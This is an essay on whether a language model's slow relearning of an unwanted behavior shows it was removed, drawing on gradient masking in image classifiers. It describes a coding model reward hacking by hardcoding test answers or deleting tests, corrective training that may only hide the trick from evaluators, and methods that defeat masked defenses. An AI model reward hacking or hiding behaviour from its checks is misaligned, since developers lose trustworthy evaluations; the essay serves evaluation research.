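# Gradient masking as a precedent: does resistance to fine-tuning show that a behavior was removed?

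## What resistance to fine-tuning is taken to show

Language models sometimes learn behavior in training that their developers did not want. When developers train against it, the model usually stops showing it, at least in the situations they test, but may still have it in some form that ordinary use does not bring out. One way to check is to try to train the behavior back in. If it returns almost at once, the model probably never fully lost it. The result is harder to interpret if the behavior returns slowly or not at all. Researchers working on image classifiers met a similar problem, called gradient masking, between about 2016 and 2020.

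Suppose a developer trains a model to write code by giving it programming tasks, running its answers against tests, and rewarding it when the tests pass. One task asks for a function that checks whether one list contains another, and shows three tests, each with a pair of lists and the expected answer. The developer wants a general procedure, but the model can also pass by writing code that recognises those three pairs and returns the stored answers. That code is useless for any other lists. The task comes from the training prompts in *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), which also describe this trick. Programmers call it special-casing or hardcoding the tests. It is a form of reward hacking, which *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) defines as earning high reward without completing the intended task. Other forms include deleting the tests and exiting early with a success code.

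Suppose that the model special-cases the tests in half of the tasks where it could. The developer gives it corrective training, which is further training to remove an unwanted learned behavior, and the rate falls to about 1%. As a check, the developer trains a copy of the corrected model on examples of special-casing. The behavior takes 2,000 training steps to return to its old rate, compared with at most 50 after an earlier correction method. From this slow relearning, the developer concludes that the new method removed the behavior.

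These figures are illustrative, but real models do learn such tricks easily. In *Correct, Don't Delete* (2026), a 14-billion-parameter model was trained on 605 demonstrations of reward hacking mixed with an equal number of ordinary examples. Its hacking score on held-out tasks rose from 20.9 to 63.5 on a scale of 0 to 100. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) reports a similar effect from rewards instead of demonstrations. On a benchmark whose tests conflict with the task description, two models had hack rates of 52% and 13% after training that rewarded hacking, compared with 0.5% and 6.4% after ordinary coding training.

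### Training, correcting and retraining a model

A language model is a function with billions of adjustable numbers, its weights, written together as $\theta$. Training needs a measure of how badly the model does on some data, and the loss $L(\theta)$ is that measure. For ordinary text it is high when the model gave a low probability to the words that actually came next. The gradient $\nabla L(\theta)$ is a list of slopes, one per weight: each entry gives how steeply the loss would rise if that weight went up a little. Gradient descent moves every weight a small distance downhill and repeats:

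$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta_t)$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the step size. Each step depends on the slope at the current weights (in practice, optimizers also average over recent slopes). Gradient descent will miss a much better setting of the weights, even a nearby one, if the slope does not lead there.

Fine-tuning is the same procedure, but it starts from a trained model and uses a smaller, more specific set of data. Reinforcement learning, which is how the coding model learned its trick, trains the model on its own outputs and makes the ones that earned a high reward more likely.

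Corrective training can take several forms. The developer might fine-tune on honest solutions, or penalise hacks in a new round of reinforcement learning, or borrow a method from unlearning, the field that tries to make a model forget particular data or knowledge. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, give the standard definition of the goal. Let $p^*$ be the output distribution of a model that someone has retrained from scratch without the data to be forgotten. Unlearning then looks for a model whose output distribution $p_u$ comes as close as possible to it:

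$$p_u = \arg\min_{p \in \mathcal{P}} D(p, p^*)$$

where $D$ is some measure of distance between distributions and $\mathcal{P}$ is the set of distributions that the method can reach. For the coding model, the counterpart of $p^*$ would come from a never-trained reference, a comparable model trained without the rewards that taught special-casing. Developers of large models seldom have one, because retraining is what they wanted to avoid.

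Gradient ascent, an early unlearning method, reverses the sign of the training loss on the data to be forgotten, so that each step makes the model worse at reproducing them. This is meant to undo the original learning. Ren and colleagues doubt that it does. On their reading, the objective raises the model's output error whenever the material to be forgotten appears in the prompt, which a model can achieve while keeping the material in its weights.

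Relearning is a test for that possibility. A tester fine-tunes the corrected model on examples of the unwanted behavior and watches how fast it returns. Write $h(\theta)$ for the share of tasks in which the model special-cases the tests, and $h^*$ for a level that the tester fixes beforehand. The relearning cost, counted in steps, is

$$C = \min\{\,t : h(\theta_t) \ge h^*\,\}$$

and in the running example it is 2,000 steps for a level of one half. One can count examples or tokens instead. Either way the number belongs to a procedure as much as to a model, since a different learning rate or a different set of examples will give a different cost. Fine-tuning resistance therefore means a high relearning cost under the procedures that somebody has tried.

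### Why a fast return suggests that the behavior was only hidden

The usual argument is that if fine-tuning a model on a small part of the knowledge it has supposedly forgotten brings back much more than that part, the rest must have been in the weights already, because it can't have come from the fine-tuning data.

Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, applied this test to a version of the language model Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget the Harry Potter books. Fine-tuning on 8,000 sentences, about a tenth of the text of the books, brought the model's familiarity with Harry Potter close to that of the original Llama 2. However, the model could have learned much of this from the 8,000 sentences themselves. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, addressed this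 problem by using facts that do not help in guessing one another, such as the years of unrelated historical events. After applying unlearning to all of the facts, they fine-tuned the model on four fifths of them and tested it on the remaining fifth. For knowledge from the model's original training, this recovered at least 88% of the accuracy from before unlearning with every method they tried, as long as the method had left the model's other abilities largely intact. Hardly any of this recovery can be new learning, because the facts used for fine-tuning do not help in guessing the facts tested.

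*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (Luo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) offers one explanation of why correction would leave so much behind. Luo and colleagues trained small models on an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned them on sentences that lacked some of its rules. The models soon stopped producing the missing rules, but their internal representations continued to treat them as equivalent to the retained rules until orders of magnitude more training had passed. Luo and colleagues attribute the first change to the systematic part of the gradient, which depends on the mismatch between the model's outputs and the new data. They attribute the second to noise in the updates, which slowly shifts the weights after the outputs have adapted. If language models in general behave like this, a short corrective run would stop the behavior long before it changed the features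 behind it, and a short relearning run would only have to reverse a shallow change.

*Erase or Hide?* (Yang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports a compatible result in larger models. It estimates how much each neuron pushed the model toward or away from an answer it was supposed to have forgotten. After unlearning with common methods, the neurons that had pushed toward the answer mostly still did, and other neurons now pushed away from it. Further training can upset that balance without teaching the answer again.

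This carries over less well to special-casing, because a trick is not a list of independent facts. In one case, 605 demonstrations were enough to teach reward hacking to a model that had scored low on it before. When the coding model's trick returns within 50 steps, that may be partly because any similar model would learn it quickly. To check, the tester has to run the same fine-tuning on a reference model that was never taught the trick and compare the two. *Lost but not erased* (2026) makes a similar comparison with speech models that learned one language and then switched to another. A model that had started with German relearned it in 12.8% fewer steps than a control model that had started with a third language took to learn it, which is evidence that a trace of German had survived.

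### Why a slow return looks like removal

If hidden behavior comes back fast, then behavior that comes back slowly would seem not to be hidden. This follows as long as hidden behavior always comes back fast.

Some researchers have concluded from a model's resistance to fine-tuning that knowledge was removed. In *Reliable Unlearning Harmful Information in LLMs with Metamorphosis Representation Projection*, Wu, Wei and colleagues (2025) had a model unlearn one category of biology questions and then fine-tuned it on two neighboring categories. With most unlearning methods, accuracy on the forgotten questions passed 45% after one round of fine-tuning and reached about 50% after five, where guessing would give 35%. Wu and colleagues took this to mean that those methods mask knowledge without erasing it. With their own method, which projects the model's internal states away from directions linked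 to the forgotten topic, accuracy stayed below 40% after five rounds, and they credited the method with "complete unlearning". Yang and colleagues reason in the same way about their own method. When they retrained one model on a tenth of the forgotten questions, accuracy on the rest rose from zero to 68% after unlearning by plain gradient ascent, but only to 15% after unlearning by their method. They describe this result as "demonstrating that target knowledge is significantly removed". They also found that the neurons favoring the forgotten answers had lost influence, so their claim does not rest on relearning alone.

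How much a slow return should move anyone depends on a ratio. Let "hidden" cover every case in which whatever produces the trick is still in the weights. Bayes' rule then gives

$$\frac{P(\text{removed}\mid\text{slow})}{P(\text{hidden}\mid\text{slow})} = \frac{P(\text{removed})}{P(\text{hidden})}\times\frac{P(\text{slow}\mid\text{removed})}{P(\text{slow}\mid\text{hidden})}$$

As another illustration, suppose a removed behavior returns slowly 90% of the time. If hidden behaviors return slowly 5% of the time, a slow return multiplies the odds of removal by 18. If they do so 60% of the time, it multiplies the odds by only 1.5, which is very weak evidence. The inference is attractive because of experience with methods that weren't designed to affect relearning, and the 5% figure may be about right for those. That experience is a poor guide to a method chosen because relearning is slow after it.

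Deeb and Roger raised this problem in 2024. They noted that relearning time has no reliable baseline, so nobody can tell how many steps would show that a behavior was removed rather than hidden, and that the measure breaks down for methods designed to slow fine-tuning. *Lost but not erased* illustrates why a baseline is needed, since a tester without a control model would miss a trace that saves only an eighth of the steps.

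*UNO* (2025) compares unlearned image generators with one retrained without the forgotten class of images. On handwritten digits, every unlearned model recovered less of the forgotten class than the retrained model did under the same relearning procedure. The absence of a digit could explain why a model relearns it as slowly as one that never saw it, but not why it relearns it more slowly. Each of these figures comes from a single run, and the order was reversed on photographs of faces, but the digit result at least suggests that unlearning can interfere with training itself. General damage to the model can cause this, and *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) treats model collapse as something testers must distinguish from apparent resistance to relearning. A model that still works well might also retain the behavior while its weights have become hard to train toward producing it.

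### The same kind of search in image classifiers

An image classifier assigns a label $c(x)$, such as "cat" or "truck", to an image $x$ whose true label is $c^*(x)$. An adversarial example is an image $x'$ that differs from $x$ only slightly, within a stated limit, but that the classifier gets wrong, so that $c(x') \neq c^*(x)$. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) mostly limits the change to each color value of each pixel. On a scale from 0 to 1, no value may change by more than 0.031, which is 8 steps out of 256 and too little for a person to notice.

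The limit is part of a threat model, which states what an attacker knows, what they may change and what resources they may use. In the white-box threat model, the attacker has the classifier's architecture and weights and knows how the defense works. Claims of robustness only make sense relative to a threat model, because an attacker who may change the picture without limit can replace the cat with a truck.

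Attackers search for adversarial examples with gradients too, but they hold the weights fixed and ask how the loss changes with the image. Projected gradient descent is the standard method. Despite its name it climbs the loss $\ell$, since the attacker wants the classifier to do badly:

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_{\epsilon}\big(x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x\,\ell(x_t, y))\big)$$

Here $y$ is the true label, $\alpha$ is the step size and $\epsilon$ is the limit on how far each color value can move from its starting point. The sign function keeps only the direction of each slope, so every color value moves up or down by the same small amount. The projection $\Pi_{\epsilon}$ then moves any value that has passed the limit back to it. For example, with a limit of 0.031, a value that starts at 0.500 and rises in steps of 0.010 reaches 0.530 after three steps. The fourth step would take it to 0.540,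 so the projection sets it to 0.531. Athalye and colleagues ran between 100 and 10,000 steps of gradient descent in their attacks, depending on how many each search needed to converge.

If the attack runs to the end and the classifier still labels the picture "cat", an adversarial example may still exist within the limit. The attack has followed only one path, set by the slopes, through an enormous number of permitted images. Athalye and colleagues point out that a single working attack is enough to refute a defense, while its designer has to show that no attack can succeed. For many defenses of those years, the hopeful conclusion that no adversarial example existed turned out to be wrong.

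The image attacker uses gradients to search for a misclassified picture, and the developer of the coding model uses them to search for weights that bring back special-casing. Both searches fail or take very long, and both searchers are tempted to take this as a sign that what they were looking for does not exist.

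## Gradient masking: how a defense can hide errors it has not fixed

A tester who runs a gradient attack learns the loss at one image, $x_{\text{att}}$, where the attack ended. Robustness depends on the highest loss among all the permitted images, which may be much higher:

$$\ell(x_{\text{att}}, y) \;\le\; \max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \ell(x', y)$$

The condition under the maximum means that no color value changes by more than $\epsilon$. The left side is low if the classifier is robust, but it is also low if the classifier is fragile and the attack searches badly.

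*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016) gave the name gradient masking to defenses that produce a model which "does not have useful gradients". Its example is a nearest-neighbor classifier, which gives an image the label of the most similar image in its training data. After a tiny change to the input, the same training image is usually still the most similar, so the output stays constant and the gradient is zero. The classifier still makes errors, and other researchers had already found some by computing adversarial examples on a smoothed version of it and testing them on the original.

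A zero gradient is the simplest case of gradient masking. The gradient can also be missing, change at random each time the attacker computes it, or be large but point the wrong way.

### A one-pixel example

Take a classifier whose input is a single gray value $x$ between 0 and 1, and which has two labels, "cat" and "truck". It first computes a logit, a raw score that it then turns into a probability:

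$$z(x) = 10\,(x - 0.45), \qquad p(\text{truck}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z(x)}}$$

The classifier outputs "truck" when $z$ is positive. The input $x = 0.42$ is a cat, and the classifier labels it correctly, since $z = -0.3$. An attacker may change $x$ by at most 0.05, so any value from 0.37 to 0.47 is allowed. That range includes 0.46, where $z = 0.1$ and the classifier outputs "truck".

Without a defense, this error is easy to find. The loss for a cat is $\ell = \ln(1+e^{z})$, and its slope is $10\,p(\text{truck})$, which is about 4.3 at $x = 0.42$. The slope is positive, so the attacker raises $x$, and any increase of more than 0.03 succeeds.

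Now the developer adds a preprocessor $g$ that rounds $x$ to the nearest 0.1. The classifier receives 0.4 instead of 0.42. By the chain rule, the slope that the attacker computes is the slope of the loss at the rounded value times the slope of the rounding:

$$\frac{d}{dx}\,\ell(g(x)) = \ell'(g(x))\cdot g'(x) \approx 3.8 \times 0 = 0$$

Rounding is flat almost everywhere. For example, inputs slightly above or below 0.42 still round to 0.4. The gradient at 0.42 is therefore zero, and projected gradient descent stays there however many steps the attacker runs. But 0.46 rounds to 0.5, where the logit is 0.5, and the defended classifier also calls that input a truck.

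In this example, the rounding doesn't change any answers. Every value below 0.45 rounds to 0.4 or less, which means cat, and every value above it rounds to 0.5 or more, which means truck. The undefended classifier also switches from cat to truck at 0.45, so the defended one makes all the same errors even though the rounding has removed the slopes.

To get around this, the attacker keeps the rounding when computing the classifier's output but treats $g(x)$ as equal to $x$ when computing the slope, so the derivative of $g$ is taken to be one instead of zero. The slope of the loss at the rounded value 0.4 is then about 3.8. Using steps of 0.02, the attacker moves the input to 0.44, which still rounds to 0.4 and gives the same slope, and then to 0.46. The classifier rounds this to 0.5 and outputs "truck".

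Rounding can also correct some errors. If the classifier switched to "truck" at 0.43 instead of 0.45, it would get 0.44 wrong without the defense, and rounding would fix that. The errors between 0.45 and 0.47 would remain. A tester cannot tell from a failed gradient attack how much of the apparent improvement comes from errors that rounding corrected.

### Where masking comes from

Athalye and colleagues use the term obfuscated gradients for masking that follows necessarily from how a defense is built, as it does with the rounding. Some designers wanted this effect. In *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017) tried several ways of altering an image before classification, including bit-depth reduction, which rounds every color value as the defense here rounds $x$. They attributed the strength of their two best transformations to "their non-differentiable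 nature and their inherent randomness", which they expected would make the defenses hard to circumvent.

In other cases the masking is a side effect. Thermometer encoding, a defense from 2018, replaces each color value with a row of ones and zeros that fills up like a thermometer. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The encoding was meant to stop networks from responding almost linearly to their inputs, a tendency that some researchers think causes adversarial examples. But it jumps from one row to the next, so it has no useful slope, and Athalye and colleagues concluded that it masked gradients.

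Masking can also arise in an ordinary network in which every operation has a gradient, if training sets the weights so that the gradients point attacks in the wrong direction. This learned masking is harder to spot because it exists only in the values of the weights, whereas anyone who reads the code of a rounding defense can see where the gradient disappears.

### Defensive distillation

The best-known early case is defensive distillation, which Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, adapted from a method for compressing networks. It changes the last step of the classifier, the softmax, which turns the logits $Z_1, Z_2, \dots$ into probabilities. The changed version divides every logit by a constant $T$, the temperature:

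$$F_i(x) = \frac{e^{Z_i(x)/T}}{\sum_j e^{Z_j(x)/T}}$$

A high temperature makes the probabilities more even. The developer trains a first network at a high temperature and records its probabilities for each training image. For a handwritten digit, these might be 60% for a seven and 40% for a one. The developer then trains a second network of the same design, at the same temperature, to reproduce those probabilities. The developer sets the second network's temperature back to 1 to classify new images.

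The designers reasoned that large gradients make a classifier easy to attack, because small changes to the image then have large effects, so they wanted to make the gradients smaller. They showed that for fixed logits, a higher temperature reduces the slope of every output with respect to every input. The defense seemed to work very well, since the success rate of the attack they used fell from about 95% to 0.5%.

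However, training does not keep the logits fixed. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, pointed out that a network can undo the division by $T$ by making its logits about $T$ times larger. They found that the total size of the logits averaged 5.8 in an ordinary network and 482 in one distilled at a temperature of 100. When the temperature returns to 1, these larger logits go into the softmax undivided.

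If the correct class's logit is 5 higher than another's in an ordinary network, the other class gets about $e^{-5}$, or 0.7%, of the correct class's probability. If the lead is 100 times larger, the ratio is $e^{-500}$, or around $10^{-217}$. The smallest positive number that a standard 32-bit format can hold is around $10^{-45}$, so the computer stores zero. The gradient also becomes zero, so an attack that follows it can't change the input.

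Carlini and Wagner fixed this by dividing the logits by $T$ again when they computed gradients. This does not change any image's label, because dividing every logit by the same positive number leaves the largest one largest. With this change and two smaller ones, an existing attack made the distilled network give 96.4% of handwritten-digit images a wrong label chosen by the attacker, altering 4.7% of the pixels on average. The unmodified attack had succeeded on 0.45%, and Carlini and Wagner wrote that an attack may fail only "due to superficial reasons".

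The old attack also failed when it used the slopes of the logits themselves, which don't vanish. This version gave every logit the same importance, so it might leave a pixel unchanged because changing it would raise the score of a class that had no chance of being predicted. The attack still worked on ordinary networks despite this flaw, but the flaw made it fail when the logits were 100 times larger.

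In a longer paper, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), the same two researchers built new attacks that compare logits directly and use a more carefully chosen objective. These succeeded on every image they tried, with and without distillation. Distillation did increase how much an image had to change. For random target labels, the average distance rose from 1.76 to 2.2 on handwritten digits and from 0.33 to 0.60 on small color photographs. The increase is meaningful, at least on the photographs, but it is far less protection than one would expect from the 0.5%.

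Their experiment with the temperature is stronger evidence. In the original evaluation, the attack succeeded on 91% of digits at a temperature of 1, on 24% at 5, and on 0.5% at 100, so the defense seemed to get stronger as the temperature rose. With the new attack, Carlini and Wagner found almost no correlation (−0.05) between the temperature and the distance from the original images to the adversarial examples. Raising the temperature had weakened the old attack but left the classifier about as fragile as before.

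*On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) had reported that distillation also stops the fast gradient sign method, an attack that takes a single large step along the sign of the gradient. Carlini and Wagner tried the same division by $T$ on this attack, but it still failed, and they could not explain why. However, an attacker can get gradients from a substitute network instead. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* describes how to train one on the labels a classifier gives to many images, then use it to compute adversarial examples. Fast-gradient-sign examples made this way fooled the distilled network at every temperature tested. So a tester can sometimes prove that the errors exist without knowing why the direct attack missed them.

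### Masking learned from a weak attack

Adversarial training tries to correct the errors themselves, by training the classifier on adversarial examples with their true labels. Ideally it would choose the weights $\theta$ that give the lowest loss on the worst permitted version of each image:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \ell(x', y)\Big]$$

Nobody can compute this maximum exactly for a large network, so developers use an attack to approximate it. A strong attack with many steps is expensive because it has to run again for every batch of training images. The cheap alternative is one step of the fast gradient sign method:

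$$x_{\text{att}} = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\,\ell(x, y)\big)$$

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, noticed that training can therefore succeed in two ways. The weights can change so that the classifier labels every permitted image correctly, which is what the developer wants, or so that the slope at $x$ leads the attack to a harmless image. Both give a low loss on the attacked images. They call the second solution a degenerate minimum and compare it to reward hacking, because training meets its formal objective without doing what the developer intended.

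The one-pixel classifier can illustrate this solution. Leave out the rounding and add a small ripple to the logit:

$$z(x) = 10\,(x-0.45) - 0.3\,\sin\big(100\,(x-0.42)\big)$$

At $x = 0.42$ the ripple is zero, so the logit is still −0.3, but its slope has changed from 10 to −20. The one-step attack now lowers $x$ to 0.37, where the logit is about −1.1 and the classifier assigns "cat" a higher probability, even though it still outputs "truck" at 0.46. A tester who only checked whether the gradient had vanished would find nothing wrong, because the slope is now twice as steep.

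Tramèr and colleagues got past such local distortions by moving a short way in a random direction before computing the gradient:

$$x' = x + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(u), \qquad x_{\text{att}} = x' + (\epsilon - \alpha)\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{x'}\,\ell(x', y)\big)$$

Here $u$ is random noise and $\alpha$ is the part of the limit used for the random move. In the example, suppose $\alpha$ is 0.025. If the random move goes up to 0.445, where the slope is positive, the next step reaches 0.47, which the classifier labels a truck. If it goes down to 0.395, the next step only returns to 0.42. The attack works half of the time, while the plain one-step attack never works.

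The experiment compared two versions of Inception v3, a large image classifier. One was trained normally, and the other had gone through one-step adversarial training. The attacks altered each image to push the network toward the label it had given the lowest probability, changing each pixel value by at most 16 out of 256 levels. The table gives the share of images that each network misclassified.

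| Attack | Ordinary training | One-step adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| Random step, then one gradient step | 80.0% | 64.8% |
| Two gradient steps | 86.3% | 58.3% |

Both networks got 22.0% of unaltered images wrong. Under the attack used in training, the adversarially trained network's error rate was close to that level. Adding the random step, which takes very little computation, raised it to 64.8%. The random step helped the attacker more against this network than an additional gradient step did, so the gradient at the original image was less useful to the attacker than a random direction.

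Other measurements fit this explanation. The adversarially trained network had a larger average gradient than the ordinary one (0.17 against 0.10), as in the rippled example, so its loss had not simply become flat. The average cosine similarity between the directions chosen by a single-step and a multi-step attack was already low, at 0.13, before adversarial training, and it fell to 0.02 afterward.

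Tramèr and colleagues also used images computed on each version of Inception v3 to attack a third, undefended network. Images from the ordinary version caused errors 39.2% of the time, and images from the adversarially trained version 31.1%. The attack was therefore producing weaker images when it was run on the adversarially trained version. If that version had only learned to recognise a certain kind of altered image, the images computed on it should have caused about as many errors in the third network as those from the ordinary version.

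Putting the random step into training did not solve the problem. Tramèr and colleagues trained a network this way on handwritten digits, and it got over 90% right under the randomized one-step attack but 18% under a 20-step attack. They then took some of the adversarial examples from other networks with fixed weights, whose slopes training can't distort. This reduced masking and made the classifier more robust to images computed on other networks, but white-box attacks with several steps worked about as well as before. Three years later, *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020) described the existing one-step methods as converging to solutions that only appear robust, and proposed extra penalty terms in training to prevent this.

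This case is the closest to the coding model that no longer special-cases its tests. If a developer used a short relearning run during corrective training and rewarded slow relearning, the training could remove the trick, or it could leave the trick in place and only make the model slow to relearn it in that particular run.

### Attacks that restore the gradient

Athalye and colleagues classify obfuscated gradients by what is wrong with the gradient, and give an attack that gets around each problem. They developed these attacks on a set of defenses from a 2018 conference, most of which depended on masking.

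A shattered gradient is missing or incorrect, usually because the defense contains a step such as rounding or because of numerical problems. Their answer is Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, which the attacker in the one-pixel example has already used. Neural network software first computes the output (the forward pass) and then works backward through the same operations to get the slopes (the backward pass). Let $f$ be the classifier and $g$ a preprocessor whose output is close to its input. At an image $\hat{x}$, the attacker uses

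$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}} \;\approx\; \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}$$

The forward pass goes through $g$ as usual, and the backward pass skips it. This was enough to defeat two defenses that Guo and colleagues had tested, bit-depth reduction and JPEG compression.

When a step's output doesn't resemble its input, the attacker needs a smooth approximation of that step for the backward pass. Thermometer encoding turns one number into many, so the backward pass can't simply skip it. For level $k$ out of $l$, the encoding jumps from 0 to 1 when the color value passes $k/l$. Athalye and colleagues replaced this jump with a ramp, $\min(\max(x - k/l,\,0),\,1)$, which has a slope wherever the color value is above the threshold. The resulting gradients are slightly wrong, so the attack needs more iterations, but it still finds an adversarial example.

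The stand-in belongs only in the backward pass. When Athalye and colleagues also used it in the forward pass, the attack was many times weaker against thermometer encoding and did not work at all against another defense. This makes sense, because the attacker is then searching for the errors of a different classifier. If the forward pass is unchanged, any error the attack finds is an error of the defended classifier.

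Stochastic gradients come from defenses that make random choices each time they classify an image. One such defense resizes the image by a random amount and adds a random border. The attacker can compute a gradient, but only for one draw of the random choices, and the next draw may give something quite different. If $t$ is a random transformation from a distribution $\mathcal{T}$, the gradient that the attacker needs is that of the average output:

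$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_{t\sim \mathcal{T}}\,f(t(x)) \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{t\sim \mathcal{T}}\,\nabla_x f(t(x)) \;\approx\; \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\nabla_x f(t_i(x))$$

In Expectation over Transformation, the attacker draws $k$ new transformations at every step and averages their gradients. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) introduced the method for another purpose, to make adversarial examples that still work when the angle or viewpoint changes.

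Suppose the rippled one-pixel classifier first shifts its input by a random amount of up to 0.0314 in either direction. The slope of the logit then varies from draw to draw between −20 and 40, and it has the wrong sign about 39% of the time. Its average over all draws is 10, the slope of the straight line under the ripple.

In their strongest attack, the designers of the resizing defense used a small fixed set of random patterns. They had considered attacking many more but dismissed that as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues found that the fixed set produced images that only worked for those patterns, and they avoided this by drawing new patterns at every step. They also broke a defense that randomly switches off some of a network's neurons by averaging ten gradients per step. The classifiers remained random during these attacks. Against the resizing defense, Athalye and colleagues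 counted an image as a success only if the classifier got it wrong ten times out of ten.

Vanishing and exploding gradients, which are of little use to an attacker, tend to occur when a defense processes the image in a long loop before classifying it. By the chain rule, the overall gradient contains a factor for every pass through the loop. If each factor is 0.5, a hundred passes multiply the gradient by about $10^{-30}$, and if each is 1.5, by about $4\times 10^{17}$.

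One answer is to search only among images that the loop would leave alone. The attacker writes the image as $x = h(v)$, where $h$ is a function with well-behaved slopes whose outputs the preprocessor does not change:

$$g(h(v)) = h(v) \quad\text{for all } v, \qquad\text{so}\qquad f(g(h(v))) = f(h(v))$$

The attacker then adjusts $v$ instead of $x$ and never has to differentiate through $g$. This method, called reparameterization, changes the coordinates of the search and restricts it to part of the permitted images, but leaves the classifier the same.

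This attack seems well suited to Defense-GAN, a defense for handwritten digits. Defense-GAN uses a generator $G$, a network that turns a list of random numbers $v$ into an image of a digit. It replaces each input with the most similar image that $G$ can produce. The attacker can take $h = G$ and look for a $v$ whose image is close to the original but gets the wrong label. Athalye and colleagues found such images, with changes about one and a half times as large as those needed without the defense. If Defense-GAN always found the most similar image, it would leave these inputs unchanged and the classifier would get them wrong.

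The real Defense-GAN only finds that image approximately. It often moved the attackers' images to slightly different ones that the classifier got right, so the attack failed. Athalye and colleagues then used Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, which had already worked against a similar defense, PixelDefend, and reduced Defense-GAN's accuracy to 55%. Their results don't settle whether the defense had really corrected the remaining errors or whether the approximate gradients were still too poor to find them.

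## How masked defenses were exposed, and why attacks must be adapted to the defense

Once researchers had attacks that restore the gradient, they could check how much of the reported progress on robustness was real. Athalye and colleagues did this for the papers accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. They examined the nine defenses that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. They left out two defenses with proofs and ensemble adversarial training, whose designers claimed robustness only against attackers who cannot see inside the network. One of the nine papers proposes a detector of adversarial examples that was not meant as a defense, but argues that it is hard to evade.

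Every attack had to stay within the threat model of the paper it tested. For most papers, this meant changing no color value by more than 0.031. One paper used about half that limit, and two instead limited the root-mean-square change over the whole image. The table gives the share of images that each classifier labeled correctly under attack. CIFAR-10 has small color photographs in ten classes, ImageNet has larger photographs in 1,000 classes, and MNIST has handwritten digits.

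| Defense | What it does | Images | Limit | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Turns color values into rows of ones and zeros | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Detects attacks by an input's distance to its neighbors | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 5% |
| Input transformations | Alter the image before classification | ImageNet | 0.005 (root mean square) | 0% |
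| Stochastic activation pruning | Randomly switches off neurons | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Changes the image's size and border at random | ImageNet | 0.031 | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Replaces the image with a more probable one nearby | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Replaces the image with a similar generated one | MNIST | 0.005 (root mean square) | 55% |
| Adversarial training | Trains on adversarial examples from a many-step attack | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 47% |
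| Cascade adversarial training | Adds adversarial examples from an earlier network | CIFAR-10 | 0.015 | 15% |

The first seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Athalye and colleagues count six of them as completely broken and Defense-GAN as partly broken.

The original papers had reported much higher accuracy under attack. In the random resizing paper, the strongest attack left 32.8% accuracy, and the new attack left none. PixelDefend's accuracy fell from a claimed 46% to 9%. The PixelDefend paper had dismissed an attack on the whole system because of vanishing gradients and the amount of computation needed to obtain them.

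Thermometer encoding had the highest reported accuracy under attack, 80% when combined with adversarial training, but the new attack reduced this to 30%. Adversarial training without the encoding keeps about 50%, so the encoding had made the network less robust. The encoding's designers had trained and tested the network with an attack they built for the encoded images. That attack was weak, since it left 50% accuracy on a network without adversarial training, while the attack by Athalye and colleagues reduced accuracy to zero. The network had therefore learned to resist a weak attack, much as networks do in one-step adversarial training.

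### The defenses that held up

The adversarial training in the table is a version by Aleksander Madry and colleagues. It approximates the worst permitted image with projected gradient descent, so the network can't get a low loss just by misdirecting a single step. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples for about half of the images, which agreed with what the designers had claimed. Athalye and colleagues also recommend a set of tests for masking, and they noted that the designers had run all of them. Adversarial training is hard to apply to ImageNet, however, and a network trained against small changes to every color value gains only limited robustness to other kinds of change.

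Cascade adversarial training also held up, but its designers had claimed very little. They reported 16% accuracy at a limit of 0.015, where the network of Madry and colleagues keeps over 70%. Their figure was low and correct because they had tested the defense with a strong attack. Ranking the nine papers by reported accuracy would have put thermometer encoding far above cascade adversarial training.

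### Five warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest masking. They rest on a simple fact about searches. If one attacker may choose from a set of images $S$ and another from a larger set $S'$, then

$$S \subseteq S' \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \max_{x' \in S} \ell(x', y) \;\le\; \max_{x' \in S'} \ell(x', y)$$

The second attacker can always ignore the additional images, and the same goes for additional steps or knowledge. An attacker with more options who does worse must be searching badly. The five signs are:

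- One-step attacks work better than attacks with many steps. The longer attack could have stopped after its first step, so it has probably got stuck.
- Black-box attacks, which do without the network's weights, work better than white-box attacks. A white-box attacker can run any black-box attack. Thermometer encoding showed this sign in its own designers' tests, where adversarial examples from another network reduced accuracy to 67% and their white-box attack only to 80%.
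- Attacks with no limit on the change fail on some images. Without a limit, the attacker can replace the picture with one of something else, so every attack should succeed.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where a gradient attack finds none. A useful gradient should lead to them more reliably than 100,000 random guesses.
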